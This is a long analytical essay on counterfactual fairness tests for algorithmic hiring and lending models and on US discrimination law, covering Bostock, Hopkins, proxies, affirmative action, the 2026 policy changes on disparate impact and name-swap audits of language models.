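Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, in a simple example of college admissions, a college can satisfy counterfactual fairness only by admitting everyone with the same probability, whatever their test scores. The proof starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance of all the people she might have been in the other racial group, which is possible only if all of them have that same highest chance. If she might have had any test score, then everyone in the other group must have the highest chance. Applying the same reasoning to an applicant from that group shows that everyone in her own group must have it too.

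The result does not hold if changing race would move everyone's score by the same amount. The hiring example is such a case, because being a woman always lowers the score by 15 points. A cutoff of 70 for men and 55 for women would be counterfactually fair there, although Title VII bans different cutoffs by sex on employment-related tests. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant effects to be rare in practice. Their criticism is a strong reason not to design admissions rules around this test. It matters less to a court, which is judging one past decision and does not have to build a rule that satisfies the formula for everyone.

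In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) objects that some effects of a protected attribute are relevant. A severe visual impairment makes driving more dangerous, so a licensing model that predicts more accidents for someone with that impairment may be fair. He would let an attribute affect a prediction as much as it affects the real outcome, but no more.

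This is sensible for driving licences, but it does not match American law on sex discrimination. The Los Angeles pension formula relied on a real difference in life expectancy between men and women and still violated Title VII.

### Does it reduce to equal outcomes for groups?

Demographic parity is a much simpler standard, under which a model's predictions must have the same distribution in every group:

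P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

Demographic parity needs no causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness, the more elaborate test, adds little to it.

They first argue that a counterfactually fair model must satisfy demographic parity. Such a model relies on the unobserved background U, which they assume is unrelated to the protected attribute. If U has the same distribution among men and women, so does a score of 40 + 5U. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of Berkeley's admissions in which no hidden factor affects both sex and the other variables.

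They then argue the reverse, that anyone can turn a model with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one by treating the model's own output as the unobserved background. Changing a person's sex then does not change the prediction, by definition.

Ricardo Silva, one of the original paper's authors, rejects most of this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts the first argument only for a special case. A counterfactually fair model may, for example, use a fact about an applicant's parents, because that fact is not an effect of her own race. But the fact can still be correlated with race and produce different results for different groups. Path-specific tests have no simple connection to demographic parity either.

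Silva considers the second argument a mistake, because calling an output "background" does not make it a real cause of anything. His counterexample is a model that scores people relative to others of their own sex. In the example above, such a model might accept the more experienced half of each sex, men with eight years and women with five, so that men and women have equal acceptance rates. If every woman lost three years, the model is also counterfactually fair. But if some women lost six years and others none, it gives every woman the opposite of the decision she would have received as a man.

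Rosenblatt and Witter's claim is narrower than their title suggests. They let the developer choose the causal model, and they acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified that model. Letting the developer choose may be harmless in a mathematical proof, but an operator in court has to show what would have happened to a real applicant, so it can't choose a causal model just because that model clears it.

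The part of the argument that remains valid is more useful to plaintiffs than to operators. Where its assumptions hold, unequal acceptance rates prove that the model is not counterfactually fair to everyone. But an operator could hire men and women in equal proportions and still have rejected a particular woman because of her sex, so equal rates prove nothing about her case.

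## Can a person's race or sex be changed while everything else stays the same?

Anyone who asks how a model would have scored a woman if she were a man has to decide what else about her stays the same. The U.S. Supreme Court faced the same choice in *Bostock*, and the justices disagreed about it. Clayton County, in Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league. Title VII does not mention sexual orientation, so he had to show that the county fired him because of his sex.

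### Two comparators for one man

The majority assumed, as the employers wanted, that "sex" means only biological sex. It then imagined changing Bostock's sex while keeping his attraction to men. The county would not have fired a woman for being attracted to men, so Bostock's sex was a but-for cause of his firing.

An event can have several but-for causes, like the two drivers' mistakes in the Court's car crash example. Bostock would have kept his job if he had been a woman, and also if he had been attracted to women, so his sex and his sexual orientation were both causes, even if the county objected only to his orientation.

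Justice Alito, who dissented, instead held Bostock's attraction to his own sex fixed. Changing Bostock's sex then produces a gay woman. An employer that fires gay men would presumably fire her too, so on this comparison sex made no difference.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, point out that both descriptions are true of the same man. Neither the idea of causation nor the text of Title VII determines which description to hold fixed. Someone must therefore decide what counts as one thing before the instruction to change one thing at a time can help.

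In a further argument that works well for models, the majority imagined a job application with a box for gay applicants to tick. It observed that nobody could write instructions for the box without using a word such as "man", "woman" or "sex". A program that rejected gay applicants would likewise have to compare the applicant's sex with the partner's sex and reject the applicant if they matched. Changing either input alone reverses the result, but Alito's comparison changes both, so they still match.

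### What race and sex consist of

A federal appeals court once said that the central question in any job discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been a different race and "everything else had been the same". Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, cites this passage to support his account of discrimination.

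Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects to the formula because she thinks it rests on a mistake about race, not because race is hard to change in practice. Her title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to see how New York treats a white man. Researchers do something similar when they show employers matching applications with different signs of race.

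But these methods change only the signs of race. Kohler-Hausmann, a constructivist about race, believes that history rather than biology created racial categories. Slavery, colonisation and segregation divided people into groups, and skin colour came to matter as a sign of which group someone belonged to. The signs also affect how people interpret everything else about a person. If an employer reads the same career gap differently in a Black applicant's file and a white applicant's, the two files differ in more than race.

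*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to sex by distinguishing what causes a thing from what is part of it. A rock can cause a window to break, and each exists without the other. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause or effect of it. A Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if the Church had no Mass, no pope and no belief in the resurrection, the category "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, so a researcher could not measure the effect of being Catholic.

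Berkeley admitted 44% of men but only 35% of women, although the gap vanished within departments. A causal diagram of these admissions treats the choice of department as an effect of sex, so a researcher can hold department fixed and measure any remaining effect of sex. This method assumes that one link in the diagram can change while all the others stay the same, a property called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. Without such associations, they argue, sex would not have the same effect on an admissions officer.

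They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unfair, but it is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because attached earlobes have no wider effect on people's lives. It would become that kind of wrong if society had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Sex discrimination is therefore a distinctive wrong because of the same social patterns that a test sets aside to isolate sex.

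Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what it would mean to say that Nora, a Latina applicant, would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. They consider it scientifically outdated to treat race as a biological trait, which one could imagine changing alone. If race does not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct, changing it alone leaves out the history that gives it meaning.

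Kasirzadeh and Smart add that people can disagree about which imaginary world is most similar to ours. Nora might have the same income and address but different ancestors, or she might come from a family that had never faced discrimination and had more money as a result. The lender could reject her in the first world and accept her in the second. They do not rule out all such comparisons, but they want developers to state and justify their view of race before making them.

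### Which man should a court compare with Hopkins?

Partners at Price Waterhouse thought Ann Hopkins was too aggressive, and some thought so because she was a woman. Suppose a similar firm used a model that rated candidates' assertiveness from 0 to 10. The expected rating is 8 for men and 4 for women, and the model subtracts 2 points from a candidate's score for each step above or below it. All three candidates below start with 75 points, and the cutoff is 70.

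| Candidate | Assertiveness | Expected rating | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 8 | 4 | 67 | Rejected |
| Equally assertive man | 8 | 8 | 75 | Accepted |
| Man equally far from expectations | 4 | 8 | 67 | Rejected |

The outcome of the case depends on which man the woman is compared with, since the model and the woman are the same in either comparison. She lost the partnership because of her sex if the comparator is the equally assertive man. If it is the unassertive man, she lost it because she was unconventional, and the firm can say that it treats unconventional men just as badly.

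American courts now prefer the first comparison. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court discussed an employer who fires a woman for being insufficiently feminine and a man for being insufficiently masculine. It concluded that the employer has discriminated twice, because Title VII protects each of them as an individual.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an employer who rejects anyone who dresses androgynously. The majority's method finds no discrimination here, because the employer would still reject an applicant if her sex changed and her clothes stayed the same. They think this is plainly sex discrimination, because the policy enforces rules about how men and women should look.

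Even the first comparison is hard to apply to the real Hopkins. It requires a man with both her strengths and her faults, and the firm may never have had one.

### Changing the record instead of the person

An expert running an attribute-swap test changes only the entry for sex in Hopkins's record and does not need to imagine her as a man. The change is possible whatever race and sex really are. If the score rises, the model used the entry, and that finding holds under any theory of society.

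Kohler-Hausmann accepts part of this reply, agreeing that studies with matching applications can provide evidence of discrimination. But in her view they do so because most people believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the studies isolate the effect of race.

The reply also relies on the rest of the record being free of bias. Suppose the assertiveness ratings come from colleagues, who give a woman 8 for behaviour that would earn a man 6. Changing the entry for sex leaves the 8 in place, so the test compares her with a man who behaved more assertively than she did, and may miss the colleagues' bias altogether.

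The result of the swap test also depends on what the firm records. If the firm stored only the number of steps between each candidate and the expected rating, the woman's record would contain a 4. Changing the entry for sex would then not change her score, even though someone used her sex to calculate the 4. An operator could therefore pass the test by using sex at an earlier stage.

### Adjusting the comparator

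Álvarez and Ruggieri respond to Kohler-Hausmann with their adjusted comparator, such as the man with 18 papers whom they compared with Clara. They agree that holding everything else fixed can ignore how race and sex shape people's lives, but they want to improve the comparison rather than abandon it.

They tried both approaches on the law school records that Kusner and colleagues had used, with a made-up admission rule based only on college grades and test scores. For each non-white applicant, the standard method compared rejection rates among the 50 most similar non-white applicants and the 50 most similar white ones. The adjusted method first estimated the grades and test score the applicant would have had if white, and then looked for white applicants close to that profile. The standard method flagged 61 possible cases of race discrimination, and the adjusted one flagged 337. For sex,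 the figures were 229 and 253.

The rule never used race and would treat any two applicants with identical grades and scores alike, so the 61 cases must come from matches that were close but not exact. The adjusted method's figure is much higher because the researchers' equations include an effect of race on grades and scores. That figure is useful for studying inequality, but it doesn't show that the law school treated anyone worse because of race.

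Adjustment also does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main objection, because the equations still treat race as a separate thing that affects grades. It helps little in Hopkins's case, since no equation can establish how aggressive she would have been as a man.

### What would have had to be different?

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) hold the protected attribute, such as race or sex, fixed. They suppose that the result had been different and ask what else would have had to differ to produce it. In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but only qualified members of the minority group. To be hired, an unqualified minority applicant would have had to be qualified, a change that no majority applicant would need.

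The third woman in the first example scored 55 points, 15 short of the cutoff. A man with the same qualifications would have been only 10 short. The model therefore required more of her than of him, and we can see this without imagining her as a man.

That comparison is good evidence that sex was a motivating factor. It does not address the same-decision defence, because the operator can accept that she needed 15 points and still prove that she would have failed without the subtraction.

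The results also depend on which differences count as part of a person's opportunities. Bynum and colleagues tested four ways of predicting law students' grades, one of which was random guessing. One of their criteria requires that the changes a person would need to get a given result match those the rest of the population would need. When they counted admission test scores among a person's opportunities, all four methods failed this criterion, even random guessing. They conclude that fairness may require changing the conditions that produced the unequal scores. But because random guessing also fails the criterion, an operator's failure to meet it cannot show that the operator discriminated.

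### Removing the discrimination

A court judges what an employer did, so perhaps it needs to know only how the employer would have treated the same person if it had perceived their race or sex differently. Kusner and colleagues defended counterfactual fairness partly by arguing that experiments can change how people perceive someone's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, report that focusing on perceived race is now the main approach in research on causation, and that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

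Kasirzadeh and Smart object that one still has to say what people perceive when they perceive race. This matters in Hopkins's case because the partners noticed that she was a woman and also judged her by their expectations of how a woman should behave.

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann suggest that a court in a discrimination case would do better to decide first what the employer did wrong, and then ask whether the plaintiff would have suffered the same loss without it. They take this approach from accident law. If a driver going 65 miles an hour in a 25 zone hits a child, a court asks what would have happened at 25, rather than at 70 or if the driver had stayed at home, because 25 was the legal limit.

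This approach fits the same-decision defence well. Under the 1991 Act, the question is what the employer would have done without the forbidden motive, not what it would have done if the plaintiff had been a man. Judge Gesell asked much the same question when he tried to work out how much criticism of Hopkins would have remained without the stereotypes. But the approach requires a view of what counts as discrimination, and Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann acknowledge that they do not offer a full theory of that.

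They also warn that if "sex" means only biology, almost every case becomes mixed-motive, because even an employer with a "no women" rule acts partly on a belief about which jobs suit women. They fear that plaintiffs would lose their right to damages. The danger is smaller than they suggest, because the 1991 limit on remedies applies only if the employer proves it would have made the same decision without considering sex. An employer that turned away a qualified woman under such a rule would struggle to prove that.

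There can be more than one way to remove the discrimination, and the outcome can depend on which one is used. In the assertiveness example, the woman would score 75 and pass if the firm dropped the deduction or expected a rating of 8 from everyone, but she would score 67 and fail if it expected a rating of 4 from everyone. The firm would prefer the last version, because its model would then treat men and women alike and still reject her, but it cannot rely on that standard as its lawful reason because it never held men to a rating of 4.

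## What if the operator removed the attribute, or used it to correct bias?

An operator can delete the field that records sex, but the model may then rely on proxies for it. If the operator instead uses sex to offset a bias against women, a rejected man may sue. In either case, a court must work out how sex affected the score before it can determine what the operator would have decided if sex had played no part.

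### How a model rebuilds a deleted attribute

Suppose an operator has years of past scores, and someone took 5 points off every woman's score. The operator deletes sex from the records and trains a new model to predict those scores. The records still show whether each applicant had a career gap and whether they had ever worked part-time. Neither fact affects how well people do the job, but 80% of women and 20% of men have a career gap, and the same percentages have worked part-time. Within each sex, having a career gap doesn't make someone more or less likely to have worked part-time. The table covers 100 women and 100 men with equal qualifications.

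| Career gap or part-time work | Women | Men | Share who are women | Points the new model takes off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 4 | 94% | 4.7 |
| Only one | 32 | 32 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Neither | 4 | 64 | 6% | 0.3 |

Of the 68 applicants with both, 64 are women who lost 5 points and four are men who lost none, an average loss of 4.7 points. A model that fits the past scores closely will deduct that average from each of their scores. Women now lose 3.8 points on average and men lose 1.2, so removing the attribute still leaves a gap of 2.6 points, about half the old penalty. With more proxies, the gap would be closer to the original 5 points.

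A woman with both a gap and part-time work who deserved 74 points gets 69.3 and misses the cutoff of 70. An expert who tries an attribute-swap test finds no sex field to change, so her score stays at 69.3 and the model passes. The model would pass this test no matter what it had learned from the old scores.

Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, describes a similar case at Amazon, which trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned the project.

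### Where the proxy came from

If an operator penalises career gaps as a proxy for sex because it wants fewer women, that is disparate treatment, just as an explicit subtraction would be. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) takes the same view of race, treating neutral-looking actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. To show that it would have made the same decision anyway, the operator would have to remove the gap penalty, because it would not have adopted the penalty without the unlawful motive. It could not justify the penalty by discovering later that gaps predict performance.

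In the example above, the model learned the proxies without anyone choosing them, and it is much less clear whether that counts as disparate treatment. Bent describes Sullivan's hypothetical of a computer that is told only to pick good employees and starts sorting people by sex because sex correlates with its target. Even then, an employer that relied on the computer might not have the intent that Supreme Court precedent requires. Sullivan thinks the text of Title VII should cover this case anyway, because the employer has still refused to hire people, or classified them, on the basis of sex.

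The operator's position gets worse once it knows what the model is doing. Whether knowledge alone is enough is an open question, which Bent credits to the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. It has not been enough in constitutional cases, where the Supreme Court has required that the decision-maker acted at least partly because of the harm to the group. A plaintiff would therefore want to show that the operator refused to fix the model even though it would have lost nothing by doing so. The plaintiff in the example can also argue that the model in her case learned from scores that someone had deliberately lowered.

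To show that it would have made the same decision about her, the operator would have to remove the full 4.7 points. It could do this by adding 5 points back to every woman's past score and retraining the model, but not by deleting the sex field, which it has already removed.

Proxies are hardest to deal with when they also predict performance. Suppose applicants with both a gap and part-time work really do perform 2 points worse, and the model deducts 6.7 points. Deducting 2 points from all such applicants, men and women alike, is not disparate treatment, though it may have a disparate impact. The other 4.7 points still come from the old penalty on women.

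| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Score before any deduction | 76 | 71 |
| Score as the model calculated it | 69.3 | 64.3 |
| Score without the 4.7 points | 74 | 69 |
| Score without either deduction | 76 | 71 |

The same-decision defence fails against the first woman, who would pass without the 4.7-point deduction. It succeeds against the second woman only if the operator can separate the two deductions, because she would pass if a court removed both.

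One way to separate them is to put sex back into the training data. The model can then attribute 5 points to sex and 2 to the gap and part-time work, and an expert can rescore everyone without the 5 points. This works here because the example is simple. With hundreds of interacting inputs, experts could reasonably disagree about how much of a deduction reflects performance.

### Why one applicant's result does not answer a disparate-impact claim

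If the operator proves that the second woman would have failed anyway, it has answered her complaint about her own rejection. A disparate-impact claim is about whether the operator may use the model at all, given its effect on women. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 30 women and 50 men pass. Proof that one of the 70 rejected women would have failed anyway does not explain the difference in pass rates.

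Her own result could still affect the remedy, because a court is unlikely to award back pay for a job she would not have got. She also could not get damages for distress, which the 1991 Act allows only for intentional discrimination.

The claim has three steps, and the burden of persuasion moves between the parties:

1. The plaintiff proves that a particular practice causes a disparity. Here, women pass at 0.6 times the rate of men, well below the EEOC's threshold of 0.8.
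2. The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to carry the burden of persuasion at the second step. Congress moved that burden to employers in the 1991 Act, which also limited the same-decision defence.

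The third step is difficult for someone challenging a model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a plaintiff who tries to build a fairer model. She can't afford the computing power, and the developer refuses to share its data or its model because they are trade secrets. Cen, Karthik and colleagues suggest that she could instead train as few as seven small models and extrapolate to estimate how much accuracy a model as large as the developer's must give up for each gain in fairness. If the employer's model is both less accurate and less fair than it needed to be, a better alternative exists even though nobody has built it.

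Cen and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data. The plaintiff would still need to get a small sample of the training data and an estimate of the model's size from the defendant. But this is much less than the whole model, so a judge might be more willing to order the defendant to disclose it.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that an employer could not defend a test that disadvantaged Black candidates by showing that it had promoted them at a higher rate overall. Connecticut required candidates for supervisor posts to pass a written test, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with almost 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%). The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and the test had stopped some of the Black candidates from competing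 any further.

Under *Teal*, an operator whose model screens out too many women cannot defend it by having recruiters favour the women who get through. The case also shows that disparate impact is not only about group totals, since the plaintiffs were people the test had excluded.

### Disparate impact in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact theory. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (JURIST, 2026, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*). That December, the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules on federally funded programmes. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening applicants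 with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Its plan to withdraw the general guidelines on hiring tests had gone to the White House for review, Law360 reported.

The legal basis for the EEOC's change of course is the opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel issued in June 2026. The office argues on constitutional grounds that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to avoid it. To prevent this, it would change all three steps. Plaintiffs would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the disparity. Courts would presume that tests and other requirements are job-related, so only irrational or arbitrary practices could fail. A plaintiff's alternative would have to work just as well, and any reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness would count against her.

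On that reading, a model trained to predict job performance would almost never fail the second step. But the reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, which makes the employer prove business necessity and does not mention intent. The Supreme Court also said in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established the theory, that good intentions do not excuse a practice that operates as a barrier. The office's best authority is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court read a ban on discriminatory results in voting to require a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could read Title VII the same way, but it has not yet done so.

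The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Workers can still sue employers under Title VII or state law. The office also left age discrimination aside, because age does not raise the same constitutional concerns as race.

Credit rules have changed more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, now says the Act does not recognise disparate-impact claims. Its new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed.

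Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Courts decide for themselves what the Act means, so they may reject the bureau's reading. Mortgage applicants can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that that law covers disparate impact.

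As disparate-impact claims become harder to bring, more will depend on whether a plaintiff can prove intent and, if so, whether the operator can show that it would have made the same decision without the protected attribute.

### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about how to prove that a neutral-looking policy was intended to discriminate. The case concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, where the school district enters children in a lottery if they meet thresholds, including one for test scores. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that children at richer schools, which many of the district's Asian American children attend, need higher scores to qualify.

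A group of parents says the district designed this policy to admit more Black and Latino children and fewer Asian American ones. The district calls it a "colorblind lottery". A swap test would support the district, because changing a child's recorded race would not change her chance of a place. But the test result would be the same if the district had chosen the policy as a proxy for race.

The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American children still made up at least as large a share of the students the district admitted as of those who applied. The Supreme Court will decide whether challengers must show disproportionate harm before a court considers other evidence of intent.

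The answer depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that Asian American children make up 20% of applicants and that a new policy cuts their share of places from 40% to 25%. Their share of places is still larger than their share of applicants, but it is more than a third smaller than it was under the old policy.

The parents argue that the lower courts' rule would let a government set a racial target, hit it and avoid any inquiry into its motives. That is a serious problem, because an official who deliberately cut the group's share from 40% to 25% would have acted on race whatever the applicant pool looked like. But the old policy is not a neutral baseline either, because it may have favoured some children unfairly, and a fall in their share does not prove that anyone intended to harm them. This is a good reason to let courts consider the other evidence, which could show whether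 the fall was deliberate or a side effect.

The case is about the Constitution, so it would directly affect models that public bodies use. Suppose women are 20% of a city's job applicants, and the city adjusts its hiring model until their share of hires falls from 40% to 25%. If the lower courts are right, women could lose a constitutional claim before the city had to prove anything, including that it would have made the same decisions anyway. The Supreme Court had not heard argument by early December 2026. Florence (2026), in *The Supreme Court Just Took a Magnet School Admissions Case*, expects argument in early 2027 and does not expect the justices to rule on whether the admissions policy is lawful.

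### When the model uses sex to correct bias

Suppose an employer finds that managers underrate women by 5 points on average. Its model relies on those ratings, so the employer adds 5 points to every woman's score. A man who scores 67 fails, but he would score 72 and pass if his sex were changed, so the model fails the swap test. Title VII protects men and women on the same terms, as the Supreme Court confirmed for majority groups in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

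The employer might still have a same-decision defence. Without the forbidden motive, it would have given no one the 5-point bonus that women received, and the man would still have failed with 67 points because the cutoff is fixed. On that reading, the employer would still have broken the law but would not owe damages to the men it rejected.

The defence is weaker if the employer has only ten places. A man with 70 points might come eleventh because the bonus raised a woman's score from 67 to 72. Without the bonus, he would have come tenth and got the job.

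The employer may instead argue that the bonus is not discrimination, since it only makes the ratings accurate. But the bonus is accurate only on average, because managers will have underrated some women by more than 5 points and others not at all. The Los Angeles pension formula was also accurate on average, and it was still unlawful.

### Is the correction lawful?

Bent offers the fullest argument that it can be. He imagines an employer whose tests suggest that its hiring model would reject too many minority applicants. Before using the model, the employer adds a constraint that takes race into account. A rejected applicant then sues for disparate treatment.

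Bent accepts that the applicant has an initial case. A programmer who writes a race-aware instruction supplies the intent that a model lacks. The applicant could also prove but-for causation by rerunning the program without that instruction. If she passes, she has unusually strong evidence, but if she still fails, the employer can use the result to show that it would have made the same decision anyway.

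The employer then needs a justification, which *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) makes hard to establish. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white, as were seven of the nine eligible for captain. The city feared a disparate-impact claim and threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for believing that keeping them would have made it liable.

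To meet that standard, the employer needs evidence of unequal results and good reason to think it would lose at the later steps of a disparate-impact claim. Bent doubts that his hypothetical employer could show the latter, since a model built to find good employees is arguably job-related and a fairness constraint usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The Office of Legal Counsel's view of disparate impact would make this even harder to show. If only irrational practices can break the law, an employer with a reasonable model has almost no liability to fear, and so no legal justification for using race to correct it.

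Bent relies instead on two older rulings that allow voluntary affirmative action, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). An employer may consider race or sex under these rulings to correct a clear imbalance in a traditionally segregated kind of job. Its plan must not unnecessarily harm other workers, and must be temporary if it reserves a set number of places. A federal appeals court has distinguished plans that employers adopt in advance from decisions to throw out results afterwards, as New Haven did. The employer Bent describes acted in advance. He would extend the rule to employers with no existing imbalance if their tests showed that the model was likely to create one.

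The ban on adjusting employment-related test scores by race or sex is another obstacle. Congress passed it in 1991 to stop the Labor Department from converting scores on a general aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group. The same raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a Black candidate at the 83rd. Bent argues that a model predicting success from many facts about a person is not a "test". This is plausible for a model that uses employment histories, but much less plausible for one that scores applicants' answers to questions.

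Pauline Kim, another law professor, reads *Ricci* more generously. As Bent presents her view, the firefighters had studied for an announced exam and could expect the city to honour the results, whereas no applicant is entitled to a particular model. An employer that finds bias in its model may therefore stop using it. Bent agrees, but says that dropping a model is different from adding race to the calculation, which can deny a particular person a job because of race. He is right, which is why he needs the affirmative action rulings.

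The Office of Legal Counsel argues the opposite, that nothing in Title VII authorises racial preferences. It relies on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended race-conscious college admissions, and suggests that this and other recent rulings have undercut *Weber* and *Johnson*. It also cites *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026), in which a federal appeals court held that "a diversity preference is not a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason" for an employment decision.

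The Supreme Court did not interpret Title VII in the Harvard case and has not overruled *Weber* or *Johnson*, so lower courts must still follow them. But relying on Bent's argument is riskier for employers now than it was in 2020. He drew support from EEOC rules that encouraged affirmative action in response to a likely disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel has declared those rules unlawful, and on 30 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded related guidance on voluntary plans (Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*).

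Lenders have lost similar encouragement. The CFPB's new rule restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for underserved groups. Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven federal agencies had withdrawn their 2022 guidance supporting such programmes.

### Auditing, training and deciding

An operator can also use sex as an attribute without any applicant's own sex affecting her score. The table shows what an expert would have to undo to tell whether a correction changed an applicant's result.

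| Use of sex | Does changing an applicant's recorded sex change her score? | What the expert would have to undo |
|---|---|---|
| To compare pass rates in an audit | No | Nothing, unless the operator changed the model afterwards |
| To choose the model's weights during training | No | The fairness constraint, by training the model again |
| To adjust each applicant's score | Yes | The adjustment, by rerunning the model |

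Auditing carries the least legal risk, because knowing how a model affects women is not itself a reason to reject anyone. Acting on the results is riskier. Bent thinks New Haven could lawfully have given the written exam less weight for everyone if it had decided to before announcing the exam. The Office of Legal Counsel's objection to neutral actions that aim to change the racial balance seems to rule out such a change. If the Montgomery County parents win, people who object to such changes may find it easier to get their claims heard.

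Using sex only in training avoids the swap test but doesn't solve the legal problem. A model that doesn't use sex when it scores people may still raise women's pass rate by rewarding something that more women have, such as part-time work. Bent cites an objection by Zachary Lipton and colleagues that this method can treat people of the same sex differently because of irrelevant facts. A woman who had never worked part-time would miss the reward, while a man who had would get it. A man who missed out could also argue that the operator chose the reward because of sex, just as a woman could if an operator penalised career gaps to keep women out. The operator would need an affirmative action plan or some other justification to answer him.

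An operator has a stronger case if it can trace the bias to its own past discrimination. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that employers may sometimes take race into account to remedy specific instances of past discrimination. In the first example, the operator knows that someone took exactly 5 points off every woman's past score. It can add those points back and train the model on the corrected scores, so that the model does not learn the old penalty through sex or its proxies. An operator that knows only that fewer women pass does not know how many points to add.

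## What happens when researchers swap the attribute in current models?

An operator can test how its model treats women by sending it the same application twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. Researchers have run this kind of test many times on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which employers also use to assess résumés. Recent studies mostly find small average effects, often in favour of women and Black candidates. But the average effect can be small even when swapping the name changes many decisions, and fewer studies count those changes.

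### Matched applications

The design comes from experiments on human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under different names, and those with White-sounding names received substantially more callbacks. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to ChatGPT, using names to signal sex.

These audits have become large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,006 real job postings and about four pairs of invented candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a Black-sounding name and the other a White-sounding one. Other researchers leave names out and state the candidate's race or sex directly.

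A human employer would probably notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so experiments on people usually compare average callback rates. A model can assess the same application under both names with no memory of the first, so researchers can also measure the flip rate, the share of individual decisions that change with the name.

### How an average of zero hides changed decisions

Suppose four women apply to an employer whose model has a cutoff of 70, and an auditor reruns each application under a man's name.

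| Applicant | Score with a woman's name | Score with a man's name | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 68 | 72 | +4 | Rejected, then accepted |
| Beth | 72 | 68 | −4 | Accepted, then rejected |
| Carol | 60 | 63 | +3 | Rejected both times |
| Diane | 80 | 77 | −3 | Accepted both times |

The average change is zero, and the model accepts two of the four applicants under either set of names. But half the decisions flipped, and Anna has good evidence that the model rejected her because of her name.

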